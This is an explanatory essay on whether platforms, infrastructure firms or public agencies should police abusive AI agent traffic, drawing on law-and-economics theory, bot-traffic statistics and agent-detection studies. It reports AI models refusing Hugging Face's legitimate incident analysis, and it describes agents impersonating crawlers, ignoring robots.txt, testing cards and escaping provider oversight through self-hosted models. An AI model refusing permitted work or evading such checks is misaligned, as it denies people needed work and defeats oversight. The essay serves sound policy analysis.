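# Platforms versus the state as enforcers against automated AI agent traffic

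## What is abusive agent traffic, and who could police it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as browsing, buying or posting, to pursue a goal someone has set. Abusive agent traffic is activity by agents that defrauds or deceives people, breaks into or overloads systems, or evades a valid restriction. Three groups could police it: destination platforms, which are the websites and online services where agents act; infrastructure providers, which are the companies whose machines, models and networks agents use to reach them; and public agencies, such as regulators, prosecutors and police forces.

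Automation on the internet is old, but most of it was easier to predict than AI agents are. Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that a trading bot or an ad-buying program pursued a fixed objective with a fixed set of moves, so an observer could list most of what it might do once its designers had finished it. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and it may press a button hours after receiving an instruction that never mentioned the button. Website operators, security teams and regulators have mostly assumed that a user has a clear intent and that someone can identify the actor, but neither assumption holds reliably for agents.

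### Four kinds of automated visitor

A delegated agent acts for a particular user, doing what that user is entitled to do. In an example from Akamai, which delivers web traffic and sells bot management, an employee asks ChatGPT to book the usual flight and hotel for a recurring trip to headquarters.

Crawlers fetch web pages in bulk for their operators. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training AI models, while Google's Googlebot collects them for both training and the search index. Search Engine Journal's *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* reports that roughly 80 percent of AI crawling is for model training. A crawler can be unwelcome even if it breaks no rules, because site owners pay for the server capacity it uses.

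Criminals and fraudsters run agents too. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot defence, studied traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run themselves. Its *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes some installations rapidly guessing at hidden directories of web applications to look for weaknesses, and others faking visits that seemed to come from social media.

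Finally, some agents do harm that nobody intended. An agent told to watch for a restock might reload a shop's page all night, and a few thousand such agents could slow the site for everyone. The closest measured case is AI crawlers. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) says that 4 percent of AI crawler sessions triggered rules against denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of requests meant to knock a site offline. The crawlers' operators probably didn't intend this, since they want the site's pages and have no obvious reason to take it down.

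The same behaviour can belong to more than one kind of traffic. HUMAN Security notes that an agent that browses a shop and checks out within seconds may be a customer's assistant or a fraud operation. Limited-edition sneakers are a harder case, because even perfect knowledge of intent does not settle whether the traffic is abusive. A person may queue for a pair by hand, but retailers have long fought bots that buy up such releases, and an ordinary agent can now do what used to require custom software.

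Whether an agent that ignores a platform's restrictions is abusive depends on which restrictions are valid, which is disputed. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times all restrict automated access in their terms of service. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) object that platforms rarely distinguish "malicious bots" from agents acting with a user's express authority. They argue that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means. On their view, a blanket ban would often be invalid and ignoring it would not by itself make a user's authorized agent abusive, though a platform that claims the right to set its own terms would still consider the agent's visit evasion.

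### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel room. The agent software sends the instruction and the contents of any open page to a model provider, the company that runs the AI model. The model returns a next step, such as a page to visit or a button to press. The software carries out that step from the machine it runs on, which may be a rented server in a data centre or the user's own laptop. The request leaves through that machine's internet connection, sometimes through a proxy service that relays it from a different IP address. Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that filters visitors and passes traffic on, so the request often reaches the CDN before the hotel's website. The website sends back a page, which the software passes to the model for the next decision. A single booking can take dozens of these rounds.

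| Link | Who operates it | How the operator can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person or company | Ends the task or withdraws the agent's passwords |
| Agent software | A developer, such as Perplexity with its Comet browser | Disables accounts or changes the product |
| Model | A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Refuses the request or closes the account |
| Server in a data centre | A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services | Shuts the server down |
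| Home connection | An internet service provider | Suspends the subscriber |
| Proxy, if there is one | A proxy service | Drops the customer |
| CDN, if there is one | A company such as Cloudflare or Akamai | Blocks, slows or challenges the request |
| Destination platform | The hotel, shop, bank or forum | Refuses the request, closes the account or cancels the booking |

Public agencies do not appear in the table because no request passes through them. They act from outside the chain, by ordering an operator to cut a link or by prosecuting the person at the start. Some links can also be missing. Thales warns that attackers can run modified models on their own hardware, which leaves no model provider to close an account. One company may also hold several links. OpenAI supplies both a model and the agent software that calls it, and Amazon runs both a shop and a cloud service.

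Who can police an agent depends heavily on where it runs. A data centre's network addresses belong to a hosting company, so a website can tell that a visit came from a server and can block whole ranges of addresses at once. The host has a record of the paying customer and can switch off the machine. A few hosts matter a great deal, since Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud together originated a quarter of the bot traffic that Cloudflare saw worldwide, according to *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025).

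An agent on the user's own machine has no such host. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that take over a browser where the user is already logged in, or that reuse its cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. The visit then comes from a household address and an account in good standing. The remaining ways to stop the agent are to close the account, which locks out the customer, or to suspend the internet connection, which cuts off everyone in the house. Criminals can make their traffic look similar by using residential proxies, services that route traffic through ordinary home connections.

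### Six tasks of enforcement

"Policing" covers several jobs that different parties may do well or badly. Suppose an agent tries stolen card numbers at a shop's checkout. Someone has to detect that the traffic is automated and harmful, identify the software making the requests, and attribute the activity to the person or company responsible. Someone must then stop the agent, punish whoever ran it, and compensate the cardholders and the shop.

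In practice, these jobs are separate, and an approach that works well for stopping agents may work poorly for compensating their victims. The shop can detect and stop the agent within seconds without ever learning who sent it, but the operator then moves to the next shop. Attribution usually needs records from further up the chain, such as a host's billing details or a model provider's logs, and Tang and Saadé recommend that agent systems record where an action originated and what authority the agent had at the time. Punishment ranges from closing an account, which any platform can do, to prison, which only a state can impose. Compensation normally requires attributing the harm to someone who can pay.

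### Robots.txt and the user-agent string

Websites have long relied on two conventions to sort automated visitors. One is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site that lists which parts crawlers may visit. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) dates the practice to 1994. The other is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself with each request, for example as GPTBot or a version of Chrome. The site owner writes a robots.txt rule for a named crawler, and the crawler looks up the rule for its own name.

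Bots can ignore robots.txt, which Belson compares to a "keep out" sign, and their operators can put anything in the user-agent string. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not originate from those companies' infrastructure. Impersonating these bots helps on sites that let in names they trust. A bot can also hide by claiming to be a browser. Some CDNs now also check cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake.

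Estimates of how often bots obey robots.txt vary. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, published by a company that sells bot analytics, put compliance at 98.5 percent in August 2026 across more than 5,000 websites. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), from a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent two quarters before. The two companies looked at different bots, sites and dates, so the figures do not strictly conflict. Neither count includes bots that pass for people. Research summarised in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for agents, suggests that crawlers obey strict rules less than lenient ones, so robots.txt may be least effective for the owners who most want to keep bots out.

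Several large companies deny that robots.txt applies to delegated agents. In December 2025, OpenAI removed language about robots.txt compliance for ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to the trade publication PPC Land. OpenAI reasons that a person requested the page. Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their own user-triggered visits, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. Site owners keep adding rules. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found GPTBot fully or partly blocked in 21.5 percent of the robots.txt files that Cloudflare scanned on November 30, 2026, up from 12.8 percent on October 5. The user-agent string is also in dispute. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity was based partly on Perplexity's choice not to identify its shopping agent there.

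### How much automated traffic is there?

Nearly all the measurements come from companies that sell to websites worried about bots, and each company counts only the traffic it handles. The most quoted figure comes from Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on June 3, 2026 that bots had overtaken humans online. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the shares of bot and human traffic. But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's public data and found much more human traffic than bot traffic. Counts of AI bots alone are far lower. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reported one by 51Degrees, and Digiday reported another by TollBit.

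| Measured by | What it sells | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, in Wheatley | CDN services and bot filtering | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.4% bots |
| Cloudflare, in TechnologyChecker | The same | Requests of every type, July to September 2026 | 35.5% bots |
| Thales | Bot protection | Traffic it observed in 2025 | 53% bots |
| Known Agents | Bot analytics | Visits to over 5,000 sites, August 2026 | 35% bots |
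| 51Degrees, in Benjamin | Device detection | Web traffic, reported September 2026 | 13% AI bots |
| TollBit, in Digiday | Paid access for AI bots | Site visits, last quarter of 2025 | 1 AI visit per 31 human visits |

Cloudflare's two figures differ mainly in what they count. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its images, fonts and scripts, whereas a crawler often requests only the page itself. Bots therefore make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Prince described the data as "a bit messy", and his claim that bots had passed humans for the first time is hard to reconcile with his own company's earlier numbers. Belson reported that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did.

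Wheatley also attributed the whole 57.4 percent to AI agents, which is far too high because the figure covers bots of every kind. Of AI crawling requests in the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare classed 47.6 percent as training and only 3.7 percent as visits triggered by a user's question, according to TechnologyChecker.

Agents proper still make up a small but fast-growing share of automated traffic. HUMAN Security reported that agent traffic grew 7,851 percent during 2025, but from such a low base that agents still made up just 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic that December. Newer figures from SEOmator suggest a higher share. OpenAI accounted for 12.0 percent of bot traffic on Cloudflare's public dashboard in November 2026, and ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its user, made 57.5 percent of OpenAI's requests. That one product therefore accounted for about 7 percent of the bot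 traffic in that breakdown. Part of the rise is an artefact, because Cloudflare's monthly data had only started listing the product again in October.

### Why bot counts do not measure abuse

Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which includes search engines, tools that check whether a site is up, and the employee's hotel booking. Thales comes closer to measuring abuse, because it sorts bots into "bad" (40 percent of all traffic in 2025) and benign (13 percent). But Thales uses its own detection rules to sort them, and it sells protection against bots. Some blocks reflect only a site owner's preference. Customers' own rules stopped 11.9 percent of AI crawler sessions, which shows that many owners do not want AI crawlers but is little evidence of whether those crawlers did anything wrong.

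The counts also miss much of the relevant traffic. Thales says that its AI figures cover only traffic that declares itself or that its systems can detect, and that a much larger portion goes unverified. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, makes the same point about agents that imitate human browsing, and cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged 7 to 15 percent of real traffic. The counts can therefore be too low or too high, and a new counting method can look like a change in traffic. On September 24, 2026, Cloudflare's worldwide bot share jumped by about two percentage points in a day, rising in the United States, Germany and Singapore at the same time. TechnologyChecker suspects a reclassification, which seems the most likely explanation.

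Even a perfect count of bots would be a poor guide to harm. A training crawler may make a million requests and use up some of a site's bandwidth, while an agent with one stolen password can empty an account with a handful of requests. Measuring abuse would mean counting the accounts taken over, the money lost and the outages caused, then working out which involved AI agents. In 2025, HUMAN Security counted an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to compromise accounts after login, but that figure covers attacks in general, not agents specifically.

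## How should one decide who enforces?

Often several parties could prevent the same harm, and since the 1970s legal scholars and economists have proposed tests for choosing among them. They wrote mostly about car accidents, burglars, dishonest clients and computer viruses, so applying their tests to AI agents means arguing by analogy. A party can pass one test and fail another.

### The cheapest cost avoider

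The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Some accidents are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves. For the others, the law should place the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not that party seems most to blame.

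The developer of an agent that reloads a shop's page all night could add a pause between requests once, for every shop the agent will ever visit, while each shop would have to buy extra servers or write its own limits. The developer is almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider. But if criminals use stolen card numbers with a free agent program on their own machines, its developer can do little after releasing it, while the shop can notice a run of failed payments. Under this test, the right enforcer therefore depends on the kind of abuse.

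Prevention costs also include the value of any legitimate activity that a precaution stops. A shop could end card fraud by agents at little cost to itself by refusing all agents. If many customers rely on agents, that precaution is expensive in Calabresi's sense.

A court may not know which precautions were worth their cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this problem in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), which concerns strict liability, the rule that a party pays for harm however careful it was. Under their test, the court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison, so the court need not make the comparison itself. The ability to act matters for agents because the person who sends an agent to book a hotel is formally in charge but may not follow the dozens of steps it takes.

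### Paying afterwards or following rules beforehand

Once the law has chosen a party, it can make that party take care through liability, which requires it to pay after causing harm, or regulation, which requires it to follow safety rules from the start. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

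What developers know about their agents is mostly a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation. A developer knows its own product and can change it within days, while an agency that set a maximum request rate for all agents would be guessing at what each one needs. Liability also costs less to run when harm is rare, since courts step in only after something has gone wrong, but an inspector has to check careful firms too.

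The other two factors favour regulation. People have too little reason to guard against harms that exceed what they own, because they can't lose more than that. OpenAI could pay for a retailer's lost day of sales, but a student running OpenClaw on a laptop probably could not. Operators can also escape lawsuits, either because nobody can trace them or because they cost each of ten thousand websites a few dollars, too little for any one site to sue over.

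Shavell's factors therefore suggest liability for large, identifiable companies and regulation for poor or hidden operators. But regulation works best on something an inspector can find before it does harm, such as a factory. A regulator cannot enforce a rule against an operator it cannot find, so to reach hidden operators, rules would have to bind the companies whose services they use.

Regulation and liability can be combined. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little about individual firms, and liability deters less when firms can't pay or don't get sued, so using both is generally better. For agents, that could mean a basic rule that they identify themselves, plus liability for harm the rule doesn't prevent.

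Liability can also discourage useful products. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which may keep firms out of a market. If an activity is worth more to society than to the firms behind it, safety standards set in advance can encourage it by reducing or removing liability for firms that comply. If delegated agents benefit the public much more than they benefit their developers, that would be a reason to offer those developers a clear standard.

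### What private enforcers gain

Private enforcers find and pursue violations for different reasons than public ones do. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) modelled a system in which private firms catch offenders and keep the fines, and concluded that the firms would enforce too much.

Suppose an offence does $10 of harm. The state could catch every offender and charge each one $10. It could instead save much of the cost of policing by catching one in a hundred and charging $1,000, which leaves the expected penalty unchanged. But a private firm that keeps the fine would spend up to $1,000 to catch someone who did $10 of harm, and competition among such firms would use up the saving. Landes and Posner compared private enforcement with ideal public enforcement, and they did not claim that real agencies do better than private firms.

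A platform that blocks an agent collects no fine, but it gains by protecting itself. Landes and Posner suggest that victims who buy their own protection buy too little, because other people benefit from the fall in crime without paying. A shop has good reason to block an agent that is testing stolen cards, but much less reason to pay investigators to trace the operator, because most of the benefit would go to other shops. Platforms are therefore likely to block many agents but do little to identify or punish their operators.

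Duplicating an investigation is also wasteful. Landes and Posner give the example of two tax authorities auditing the same taxpayer, and ten thousand shops tracing the same agent operator would be worse. This is a reason to use a shared investigator, which could be a public agency or a company that serves many sites.

Private lawsuits work well when the victim already knows who is responsible, which is true of a broken contract but usually not of a burglary. Agent cases can be of either kind. Amazon knew whom to sue over Perplexity's shopping agent, but a shop hit by anonymous card testing has no defendant to name.

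Public and private enforcers also differ in their discretion. Landes and Posner observe that rules almost always forbid more than their makers wanted to forbid. A public agency can ignore harmless violations, as police do with minor traffic offences, but competing private enforcers would pursue every violation that paid. Terms of service that ban all automated access are too broad in this way, since they cover the employee's hotel booking as well as fraud. Platforms can make exceptions too, and they do let some bots in, but they have reason to choose the exceptions that suit their business, which may not be the ones that do the least harm.

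It is less clear which system would treat innocent people better. Landes and Posner expected private enforcers to bring more cases and so, at a given error rate, to convict more innocent people. But the best fine is smaller under private enforcement, so each of those people would pay less, and the total they pay could be higher or lower than under public enforcement. Similarly, a platform may wrongly turn away thousands of visitors who lose a few minutes each, while a single mistaken prosecution can put someone in prison.

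### Gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a party that can prevent misconduct by refusing to take part, such as an accountant who will not approve false accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed the misconduct nor mainly profited from it, but might have stopped it. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, set four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
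- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

When an AI agent breaks into websites, penalties do little to deter an operator whom nobody can find. The provider of the agent's model could act as the enforcer instead. The provider may worry about its reputation, but it does not bear the websites' losses. It handles every instruction the agent sends, so some detection should be affordable. Its main weakness as an enforcer is reliability, because a criminal whom one provider turns away can try another or run a modified model at home.

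The same problem affects every gatekeeper an agent's operator chooses, including the cloud host and the proxy service. But an attacker cannot choose the victim's gatekeepers. If a bank uses a particular CDN, anyone who attacks it through its website has to get past that CDN. Kraakman's reliability condition therefore favours platforms and their CDNs for protecting a particular target, although an attacker can still pick a target with weaker defences.

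Gatekeepers can also disappear. Zittrain's *History of Online Gatekeeping* describes how the file-sharing company Grokster lost its court case, but the loss had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software. Newer file-sharing programs often had no central website or service to shut down. Agents that run entirely on their users' machines could similarly leave the law unable to enforce through model providers and cloud hosts.

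Lichtman and Posner (2004) apply these ideas most fully to the internet in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, where they argue that internet service providers should bear some liability when their customers spread viruses and other malicious code. (This is Eric Posner, the son of the Richard Posner who wrote with Landes.)

Holding a retailer liable for accidents caused by a delivery driver it employs matters when the driver can't pay, can't be found or can't bargain effectively. Otherwise, the two can divide the risk by contract. A company whose purchasing agent overloads a supplier's website is like a driver without these problems, because the supplier knows whom to sue and the company can negotiate with the agent's developer over who bears the loss. An anonymous operator is more like a driver who can't be found.

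When the wrongdoer is out of reach, Lichtman and Posner consider "control" and "activity level" in deciding whether a third party should be liable. Control means that the third party is well placed to detect or deter the wrong. Activity level means that making the third party pay would raise the price of a harmful activity, so that people do less of it, even if no further precaution is possible. Their case for holding internet service providers liable rests mainly on control. They doubt that activity level alone would justify liability, because a new subscriber may bring other people as much benefit as risk. The same doubt applies to delegated agents, because a higher price would discourage hotel bookings as well as abuse.

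Even a party with control may be the wrong one to hold liable. Lichtman and Posner point out that a telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring calling patterns more closely, but doing so would invade its customers' privacy and interrupt many legitimate calls. Model providers face a similar problem because the records that would help them catch an abusive agent may also contain a customer's email or medical bookings.

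Some parties lack control because they gave it up. Lichtman and Posner want courts to be sceptical when such parties use their lack of control as an excuse, and they criticise taxi businesses that make each cab a separate company. They also recognise that liability could lead internet service providers to keep fewer records, and suggest that the law could penalise inadequate record-keeping. In a case about AI agents, a court would have to decide whether a provider deleted its logs to protect its users or to avoid knowing what they did.

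Holding one party liable can make others careless. If model providers paid for every account an agent took over, shops would have less reason to ask for a second proof of identity at login. Lichtman and Posner would divide liability according to how careless each party was, as courts can when a driver and a pedestrian were both careless.

### The overblocking objection

Critics of this kind of liability worry that companies will block too much. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani argued that internet service providers do not capture the full value of the conduct they police. A provider that drops a risky customer loses a subscription fee, while the customer may lose their livelihood. Neal Katyal, another legal scholar, also warned that liable providers would purge risky subscribers, but did not oppose liability in every case.

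Lichtman and Posner reply that most sellers in competitive markets gain little from one more customer. In their view, the relevant concern is that each internet user also benefits third parties, such as online shops and friends. But restaurants also benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, and nobody suggests that cities should therefore stop enforcing the health code. They argue that governments should subsidise internet access if it is worth more to society than subscribers will pay. They add that viruses also drive people offline, and less selectively than a provider that charges risky customers more.

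Leaving abuse alone does also exclude people, but the restaurant comparison is weaker for agents. A health inspector can make a kitchen cleaner without turning diners away, whereas a filter works by blocking visitors and sometimes blocks legitimate ones. A subsidy can bring back customers who left because of the price, but not those whose agents were wrongly blocked as fraudulent, and anyone who could identify those customers could simply let them in. Some platforms may even gain from a wrongful block, for instance if the agent would have skipped their advertisements. A comparison of enforcers therefore needs to count the value of legitimate use separately.

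### A formula for comparing enforcers

One way to compare enforcers is to write Calabresi's total as a formula, with a separate term for wrongful blocks. The social cost of making party *i* the enforcer is:

**L = c + (1 − d)H + fB**

Here *c* is the cost of enforcement, *H* is the harm that would occur if nobody acted, and *d* is the share of that harm that the party prevents. *B* is the value of all legitimate use, and *f* is the share of legitimate use that the party blocks. Only *c*, *d* and *f* differ between parties.

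All the figures in the table are invented. They set *H* at 100 and *B* at 400, in any unit of money.

| Enforcer | c | d | f | Harm left | Legitimate use lost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Platform | 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | 75 |
| Model provider | 8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 8 | 66 |
| Public agency | 10 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 80 | 2 | 92 |
| Platform with a stricter filter | 5 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 15 | 120 | 140 |
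| Platform and model provider, filtering independently | 13 | 0.85 | 0.118 | 15 | 47 | 75 |

The platform prevents more harm than the model provider and spends less doing it, but the provider has the lower social cost because it blocks far fewer legitimate users. This ranking depends on how valuable legitimate use is. If *B* were below about 288, the platform would be the better choice. If *B* were above 2,100, it would be best to leave agents alone, because even the provider's few errors would do more harm than the abuse it prevented. In practice, *f* also depends on how accurately each party can tell abusive agents from legitimate ones.

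The stricter filter illustrates Hamdani's worry. If the platform bears all the harm from abuse but none of the cost of wrongful blocks, its own loss under the normal filter is 35 (5 for enforcement and 30 for the remaining harm). The stricter filter cuts that loss to 20, so the platform prefers it, even though the social cost rises from 75 to 140, which is worse than having no enforcement.

The platform would need to care about only part of *B* to choose better. If it lost just 19 percent of the value of each legitimate visit it blocked, the normal filter would be cheaper for it too. A shop that earns a good margin on sales to agents might lose that much, but a news site that earns nothing from an agent's visit would not.

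If the model provider bears none of the harm, filtering costs it 8 and brings it nothing, so the party whose enforcement has the lowest social cost has no financial reason to act. This meets Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers lack their own incentives. If the provider were liable for the full harm, it would pay 100 if it did nothing and 58 if it filtered, so it would choose to filter. But like the platform, it would then have a reason to filter too strictly, unless it also paid for wrongful blocks.

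Adding enforcers does not always help. When the platform and the provider filter independently, an abusive agent has to get past both, so only 15 percent of the harm remains. Legitimate agents also have to get past both, which raises the share of legitimate use blocked to 11.8 percent. Compared with the platform alone, adding the provider's filter prevents another 15 units of harm, but it costs 8 units to run and blocks another 7 units of legitimate use, which almost exactly cancels the gain. The pair also does worse than the provider alone.

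### What the formula leaves out

The public agency does badly in the example partly because *d* counts only the harm that the agency stops directly. Prosecuting one operator may deter others from starting, which is why the state in Landes and Posner's model can catch few offenders and still discourage many. If deterrence raised the agency's share of harm prevented from 20 percent to more than 46 percent, the agency would have a lower social cost than the model provider. How much prosecutions deter operators of abusive agents is an empirical question, and those who expect never to be caught may ignore them.

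The figures also assume that a blocked agent gives up. If it goes to another shop instead, the first shop avoids the harm but society still bears it. If half of the harm the platform stops happens elsewhere, the platform's true *d* is 0.35 and its social cost is 110, so society would do better without the filter. Lichtman and Posner discuss a similar problem across borders. Even if 199 countries had ideal rules, criminals could route attacks through the one country that had none. They think domestic providers could still filter what arrives from abroad, and a group of large countries could refuse traffic from places with weak rules. Refusing that traffic would be a drastic response to agents, since it would cut off every legitimate user in those places.

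The example assumes the filters are independent, but their errors may overlap. If the platform would have blocked everyone the provider wrongly blocked, the formula's total for using both would be 68 instead of 75. But overlap can be worse for the people wrongly blocked. If every shop used similar detection software, a blind customer who shops through an agent might be unable to buy from any of them. The formula gives the same total whether ten customers each lose access to one shop or one customer loses access to all ten, although being shut out everywhere is a much greater injury.

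Legitimacy is harder to quantify. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Rory Van Loo, examines how the law makes firms police other companies by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing violations. This can help regulators with few resources, but Van Loo warns that a poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The formula assigns a wrongful block the same cost whether the user can appeal to a court or never learns the reason. People might reasonably prefer an agency that costs 92 and must justify its decisions over a company that costs 66 and does not have to.

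## What does each party actually see?

A party's ability to stop abuse without mistakenly blocking legitimate users depends first on what it can see. No single party can follow an agent's task from the user's instruction to any resulting harm. The table shows what six parties can usually see, although companies differ in what they record and how long they keep it.

| Party | What it observes | What it cannot observe | How fast it learns |
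|---|---|---|---|
| Destination platform | Clicks, typing and scrolling; the account's history; the order or post itself | The user's instruction; what the agent does on other sites | Seconds for odd behaviour, weeks for fraud that a customer reports |
| CDN | Network addresses, connection details and requests, across many sites | What is normal for an account; whether an order turned out to be fraudulent | Usually seconds |
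| Internet service provider | Which subscriber connects to which service, when, and how much data passes | Encrypted contents; which person or program in the home is responsible | Minutes if it analyses traffic, otherwise when someone complains |
| Model provider | The instruction, the pages sent to the model, each step the model chooses, the customer's account | The user's real purpose; anything done with another company's model | Seconds if it monitors live, otherwise when someone reads the logs |
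| Payment firm | Cards, amounts, shops and refused payments | How the buyer reached the checkout; abuse that involves no payment | Seconds for a suspicious payment, weeks for a disputed one |
| Public agency | Complaints, incident reports and any records it compels | Live traffic; harm that nobody reports | Days to months |

A destination platform has the best view of its own site. A shop can see how a visitor fills in a form, whether the account has ordered to the same address for six years, and whether the cardholder later disputes the payment. It cannot see what the user told the agent. It also sees only its own visitors, so if an agent tries one stolen card at each of a hundred shops, each shop sees a single failed payment.

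A CDN can notice that pattern if enough of the shops are its customers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that put Cloudflare on 22.7 percent of websites in May 2026. A CDN usually decrypts the traffic it filters, so it can read requests as well as count them. But it doesn't know what is normal for a particular account, and cardholders don't call it a month later to dispute a charge. It also often has to decide whether to let a visitor through before it has seen much of the visitor's behavior.

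An internet service provider knows which household connects to which service. Encryption hides the contents, but the size and timing of the data still reveal something. *ANT* (2026), which presents a dataset of agent traffic, reports bursts of data near the start of each step an agent takes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents inside companies, lists what other researchers have inferred from encrypted AI traffic. One group worked out the topic of 53 percent of an assistant's responses. Another identified which agent produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect). These methods give only probabilities, need separate training for each agent and provider, and don't show which program or person was responsible.

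Using traffic fingerprints against abuse would come close to surveillance. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) treats this kind of analysis as an attack, because an eavesdropper who learns which agents a person uses over time can infer sensitive facts about that person. If the agent runs on a rented server, the household's internet service provider sees only the traffic between the user and the agent, not the agent's visits to websites.

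The model provider is the only one of the six that routinely sees the user's instruction. It also sees what the agent does on every site, at least for the steps that its model chooses. But the text it sees doesn't always reveal the user's purpose. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attacker's commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

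Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The company ran it on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. Attackers can get the same privacy by running an open-weight model themselves. No model provider is then watching, so nobody in the table sees the instruction unless an agency seizes the machine. A victim may not know whether there is a provider at all. At the time of its disclosure, Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

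A payment firm, such as a card network, can see that someone has tried one card at forty shops in an hour, and can refuse the next payment within seconds. It learns of other fraud only when a cardholder reads a statement and disputes a charge, often weeks later. The firm knows little about how the buyer reached the checkout, and a card number looks the same whether a person or an agent typed it. Break-ins, fake posts and overloaded servers may involve no payment, so the firm may not see them.

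A public agency starts with the least information. It usually hears about abuse from a victim or from a company, which may not be legally required to report it. But it can compel records from several companies and combine them. A shop's log may show the network address behind a fraudulent order, the internet service provider can match that address to a subscriber, and the model provider can produce the instructions the subscriber gave an agent. None of the companies can demand all of these records from the others without going to court. The agency's process is slow, and it fails if a company has deleted its logs or keeps them in a country that won't cooperate. If the agent's operator used a residential proxy, the address leads to a household that had nothing to do with the order.

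### Telling agents from people

Unless an agent identifies itself, for instance with a cryptographic signature, a platform or CDN has to recognise it from its traffic and behaviour. In several 2026 studies, such detection ranged from nearly perfect to useless.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Each agent completed about 1,000 runs, and the students completed 546 between them. The researchers recorded browser details, such as screen size and fonts, and behaviour, such as typing and scrolling. They then trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a human or a particular agent. It reached an F1 score of 0.82 using browser details alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, and several agents entered text all at once, while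 the students typed with irregular pauses.

That near-perfect score came from tasks the classifier had already seen in training. When the researchers held one task back for testing, the score for behaviour alone fell to 0.63 to 0.80, depending on the task. Part of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a shop than mistaking a customer for an agent. Combining behaviour with browser details kept the score at 0.93 or higher. But the students used their own computers, and none had the same set of browser details as an agent. Wang and colleagues warn that such a match could easily occur in practice.

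Speed also limits the combined classifier, which needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, while some agents check out within seconds.

Fayolle and colleagues tested how well each part of a connection identifies the visitor. They sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to test sites, visited the same sites themselves, and trained classifiers on about 1,370 of the visits. Classifiers using only the network address identified the visitor with 60 percent accuracy. Those using only the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the software that sends it, reached 45 percent. Combining the two raised accuracy to 81 percent, and adding browser details raised it to 99 percent. A CDN can therefore identify visitors much less reliably before the page loads than after a script on the page has inspected the browser.

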